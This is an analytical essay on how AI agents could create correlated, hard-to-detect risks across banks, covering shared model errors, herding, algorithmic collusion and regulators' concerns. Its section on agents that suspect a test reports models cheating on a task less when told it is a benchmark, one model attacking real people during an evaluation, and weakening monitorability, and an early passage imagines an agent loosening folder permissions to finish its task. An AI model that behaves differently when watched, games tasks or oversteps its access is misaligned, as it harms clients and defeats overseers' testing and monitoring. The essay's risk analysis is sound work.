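An agent's authority is what it can do without anyone's approval. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists financial services as a high-stakes setting for agents. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes. The OCC's risk tiers similarly depend more on consequences than on technology.

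An agent can do damage even when it completes its task. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its goal and leave a weakness that is hard to spot. Suppose an onboarding agent can't open a client's folder, so it loosens the folder's access settings. The case closes on time and nobody complains, but the folder stays open to the whole department. If the agent does this once a week, about 50 folders will be open after a year. OpenAI has published cases of its agents exceeding their instructions.

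The number of mistakes depends on both the failure rate and the number of cases. A clerk who handles 20 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes about one mistake a week. An agent that handles 4,000 cases a day and gets 0.1% wrong makes four mistakes a day. The 200 clerks needed to do the same work would make 40. But the agent's mistakes are more likely to resemble one another, and they may also resemble those made by agents at other banks.

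A fallback is another way of doing the work, such as an older program, a second supplier's model or trained staff. The three kinds of change affect each part differently.

| Part of exposure | Replacement | Layering | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The agent takes over the old system's decisions | Depends on whether a person approves the agent's output | The agent needs none once the new tool is running |
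| Failure rate | The agent's own | The old system's errors and the agent's, minus those that one catches in the other | That of fixed code, which repeats its errors exactly |
| Similarity across banks | High if they rent the same model | Lower while their older systems differ | Lower, unless a coding agent writes the same bug for several banks |
| Fallback | None, unless the bank maintains one | The old software survives, but the staff may not | The tool works without the agent, but the vendor's contract has ended |

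Layering is safer than replacement in most of these respects, but it can still increase the number of failures. For example, an agent that closes money-laundering alerts may miss cases in addition to those the analysts miss. Layering can also leave a fallback that wouldn't work in practice. If a bank keeps its screening engine but lets 15 of its 20 analysts go, the remaining five won't have time to read most of the engine's alerts when the agent is down.

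### Ten banks with one fault

Suppose ten banks each face a 2% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, the chance that exactly *k* banks have one in the same month is C(10, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of ten. Summing this for *k* = 5 to 10 gives the chance that at least five banks have a fault in the same month, which is about 7 in 10 million, or once in more than 100,000 years. If one shared model causes all the faults, all ten banks have a fault together in 2% of months, or about once every four years.

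Each bank averages one fault every 50 months in both cases, so a bank that validates only its own agent can't see the difference, and neither can an examiner who looks at one bank at a time.

Real banks would fall somewhere in between, since each has its own instructions, data and permissions. But even a small shared risk is enough to cause most joint failures. If the shared model accounts for a quarter of each bank's risk, or 0.5% a month, five or more banks fail together about once in 17 years, nearly 7,000 times as often as with independent faults.

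When one bank can't make payments for a day, its clients can often use another account and other banks can lend it cash. Both remedies are much weaker if half the banks have the same problem.

Banks were exposed to shared software faults before AI agents existed. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. Many banks also buy the same screening engines and core systems. Moving from one dominant vendor to several language models could therefore make banks less alike, while moving from a dozen vendors to one model would make them more alike.

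*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a research review, lists concentrated suppliers and correlated behaviour among the concerns in reports by the Financial Stability Board, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements. There seems to be no public figure for each model supplier's share of banks' agent work. But Goldman Sachs and Barclays both use Claude, and any US bank can buy the agent that FIS built with Anthropic. Banks that use different models may also run them on the same cloud.

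Exit plans can also share a weakness if they rely on the same backup supplier. Suppose ten banks each send a million requests a day to one supplier, and all ten name the same second supplier as their backup. If the backup can handle only three million more requests a day, each bank's plan will pass when tested alone, but only three banks could use theirs if the first supplier failed.

### Models that make the same mistakes

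Using different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 350 models did so, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

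On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten choices per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

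A bank that buys the two best models from two companies may get less variety than it expects, because more accurate models tend to agree more often. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only two percentage points, much less than higher accuracy did. By the study's estimates, two models from different companies agreed about 74% of the time when each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared design each added about seven points, while higher accuracy in both models added five.

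The questions may explain some of the agreement. A wrong answer that misleads one model may also mislead most people. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will be counted as sharing an error. The 60% also measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail on the same case, so it can't be used directly in the calculation for the ten banks.

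In a simulation of hiring, twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If they had ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those people were presumably poor candidates whom every employer should reject. In banking, an agent might mistakenly turn away a sound company because its papers are unusual. The company can normally go to another bank, but that may not help if the next bank's agent makes the same mistake.

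Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they approved wrong answers they would have given too. A bank that has a strong model check a cheaper one's work should expect the same problem.

Newer evidence is mixed on whether language models behave alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Begin and colleagues that attributes a monoculture among language models in prediction markets to preference optimization. Preference optimization trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, and most leading developers use some form of it, so a bank could not avoid the problem by changing supplier. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of behaviour when different models traded an asset. Models may behave more alike on some tasks than on others, and nobody has published a comparable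 measurement for onboarding or payment investigations.

### Traders that ignore the crowd

In financial markets, agents that behave similarly can cause harm even if none of them makes an error. One example is herding, in which investors disregard what they know and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), by two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether language models herd by repeating a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded a single asset.

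In the trading game, an asset ends up worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Four language models played in place of professionals. The models followed their own hints in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in the other, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models never herded in these main tests.

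They did so partly by ignoring useful evidence. In one round, the price was 62 after earlier traders had bought four times and sold once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that a bad hint left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it would sell. But each informed purchase multiplies the odds of a high value by 7/3, and each sale or bad hint divides them by 7/3. Four purchases, one sale and one bad hint give odds of (7/3)^2, or about 5.4 to 1. The asset's expected value was therefore about 84, above the price of 62, so the model should have bought. The study's fuller calculation, which allows for a few traders who know nothing, gives 83.

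Hansen and Lee report in a 2026 presentation that the models herded in 47% of decisions when the researchers added guidance on how to maximize profit. A fund would probably give its agents similar guidance, which makes the main result less reassuring. The models had also learned human habits. When green marked a good hint and red a bad one, they followed their hints almost every time, but when the colours were swapped, they did so in only 51% of decisions and traded the wrong way in 25%. All four models are now old, and Hansen and Lee warn that later ones may behave differently.

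This experiment also leaves out the danger of a shared model, as the two economists acknowledge. Each trader in the game had a separate hint with a 30% chance of being wrong, so the chance that ten hints are all wrong is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If ten funds' agents rely on the same news report, and it is equally unreliable, all ten will be wrong 30% of the time, even if none of them copies another.

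Other experiments also had mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices closer to an asset's underlying value than people do, but finished with more similar portfolios. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models reproduce the biases of human investors, and that some prompts make price bubbles worse. *Machine Spirits* suggests that earlier markets may have looked calm because they contained too little variety.

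### Algorithms that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several speculators know something about an asset's value that others don't. Each speculator is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which tries out actions and repeats those that earned the most. The algorithms learned to earn more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

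In a simplified example, two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 2,500 shares, the price rises $5 and each earns $12,500. If one buys 3,750 while the other still buys 2,500, the first earns about $14,100 and the second about $9,400. If both compete fully, each buys about 3,333 shares and earns about $11,100.

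Cautious trading is therefore more profitable, as long as aggressive trading is punished. An algorithm can learn what Dou and colleagues call a price-trigger strategy, which is to trade cautiously while prices are calm and aggressively for a while after a large price movement. Abandoning caution then earns an extra $1,600 once but loses $1,400 in every round of the price war that follows. Their other mechanism works without the threat of a price war. An algorithm that loses money on a large trade through bad luck may wrongly learn to avoid large trades, and if all the algorithms learn this, all of them stay cautious.

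Other investors bear the cost. In the example, the price moves about $6.70 towards the share's true value when the traders compete, but only $5 when they hold back.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word when there is no agreement or intent. The objection is fair, and it matters in court because US law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, but investors still trade at worse prices whatever the behavior is called. A better reason for caution is that the result comes from a simulated market, and a real one has many more traders who might notice the price gap and close it.

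These algorithms are specialized systems, so a bank can't avoid the problem by refusing to use general-purpose agents. Agents could still spread the problem if many banks asked the same coding agent to write their trading algorithms and got similar learning methods.

### Agents that suspect a test

Validation relies on a system behaving the same way in use as it did in testing. A rule engine or a credit score does, unless a programmer has written code to detect the test. An agent may behave differently in a test if it detects signs that the case is artificial, such as an invented company name or an unusually neat set of documents.

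In Anthropic's audits of a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not reporting how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm unless it changes how the agent behaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence identifying the task as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The blogger calls the findings very tentative,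 and they come from one artificial task.

Suppose a bank runs an onboarding agent through 3,000 test cases and finds that it skipped an identity check in 0.2% of them. If the agent were five times as likely to skip a check when it saw no sign of a test, as in that experiment, it would skip the check in 1% of live cases. Over 100,000 cases a year, that would be 1,000 skipped checks instead of 200. Running 30,000 test cases would give a more precise estimate of the rate under testing, but it would not reveal the higher live rate.

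An agent may behave differently in tests than in real use, and this affects some kinds of failure more than others. An agent that misreads a blurred payslip in real use will probably misread it in a test as well. Its behavior is more likely to differ when it can take a shortcut, such as skipping a slow check to finish a case or reporting work it hasn't done.

A bank can respond by hiding invented cases in the live queue, or by having staff recheck a sample of real ones. But an agent that can't tell tests from live work may also mistake live work for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, a Claude model, Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people who were not part of the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.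 The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. After six months of parallel running, where nothing it does takes effect, an agent could make a similar mistake on its first day with real payments.

Monitoring after launch complements testing, and developers now commonly use a second language model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected. Permissions and hard limits depend much less on what the agent believes. For example, ordinary software can block every payment above $10,000 whether or not the agent thinks the money is real.

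### What regulators feared in October 2026

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). By October 2026 supervisors' concerns had become more practical. Anand and colleagues report that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, asking whether the banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

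The European Central Bank joined the Bank of England in pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Officials there feared that AI could seriously disrupt markets sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank spoke of potentially major damage within six months. These accounts come from unnamed people who gave no probabilities, so they are better evidence of what supervisors are asking for than of how likely a crisis is.

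The reported questions deal with authority, suppliers and recovery far more than with how often banks' agents fail. Without failure rates from many banks, a supervisor can't tell whether ten faults in a month are a coincidence or the result of one shared problem.

In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. They warned of a potential threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Any law, they argued, should include:

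- federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free from pressure to maximize profit
- international cooperation on the pace of development
- no override of state laws, and power for states to enforce the federal ones.

Public findings on incidents may be the most useful measure for banks. A bank that discovers a fault in a shared model has little reason to announce it, though other banks using the model would benefit from knowing that day. Consistent benchmarks would let supervisors compare models, but standard tests are also the ones a model is most likely to recognize as tests.

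### The case for waiting and the case for speed

A slower pace of substitution gives banks time to find an agent's faults before all of them have installed it. Suppose ten banks plan to install the same agent, and its worst fault takes three months of use to discover. If one bank installs it each month, about four will have it when the first discovers the fault, compared with all ten if they install it in the same month. Staggering installation stops helping once the supplier updates every bank's agent on the same day, so the banks would have to stagger updates too. The last banks to update would then run longer with the faults that the new version fixes.

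Fallbacks also weaken with time. A month after switching off a matching engine, a bank could probably restart it in a day. After two years, the licence has lapsed, the people who knew its settings have left, and other systems may have changed the format of their records. A bank that replaces five systems at once may not find out which fallbacks it misses until an outage, but it could find out earlier by replacing one system a year.

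But waiting also harms people, although the harm is harder to see. OCBC confirmed about 140 more money mules a month with its new detector than with its old rules, so keeping the rules for another year would have left nearly 1,700 undetected. The new detector is a narrow statistical model, so this gain supports replacing weak systems quickly, but not necessarily with agents.

The argument for speed is strongest in cyber defence, because attackers don't have to validate anything. According to Anand and colleagues, CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. A bank that spends a year approving an agent to search its own code for flaws leaves those flaws for attackers with similar tools to find. Such an agent needs little authority, since it can report flaws for an engineer to fix. An agent that can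 shut down a payment system during an attack needs much more authority, and a false alarm could do as much damage as the attack.

Suppose, as a rough example, that an agent would save a bank $4 million a year in fraud losses, and a serious failure would cost it $100 million. Another year of testing is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than four percentage points. If the failure would also cost other banks and their customers $100 million, the threshold falls to two points. The bank doesn't pay that second $100 million, so it has a reason to launch earlier than would be best for everyone. But some of the benefits also go to others, since a mule account at one bank often holds money stolen from customers of another, and this gives the bank a reason to launch later than would be best for everyone.

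A bank can start using an agent before it switches off the old system. Most of the fraud savings begin when the agent starts work, and the old system remains available as a fallback. The illustrative bank that paid $0.4 million a year to license its old matching engine could keep it in reserve. If a serious failure would cost $100 million, the licence would pay for itself by preventing one such failure every 250 years. The bank would also have to keep some staff who can run the engine, and let them practise.
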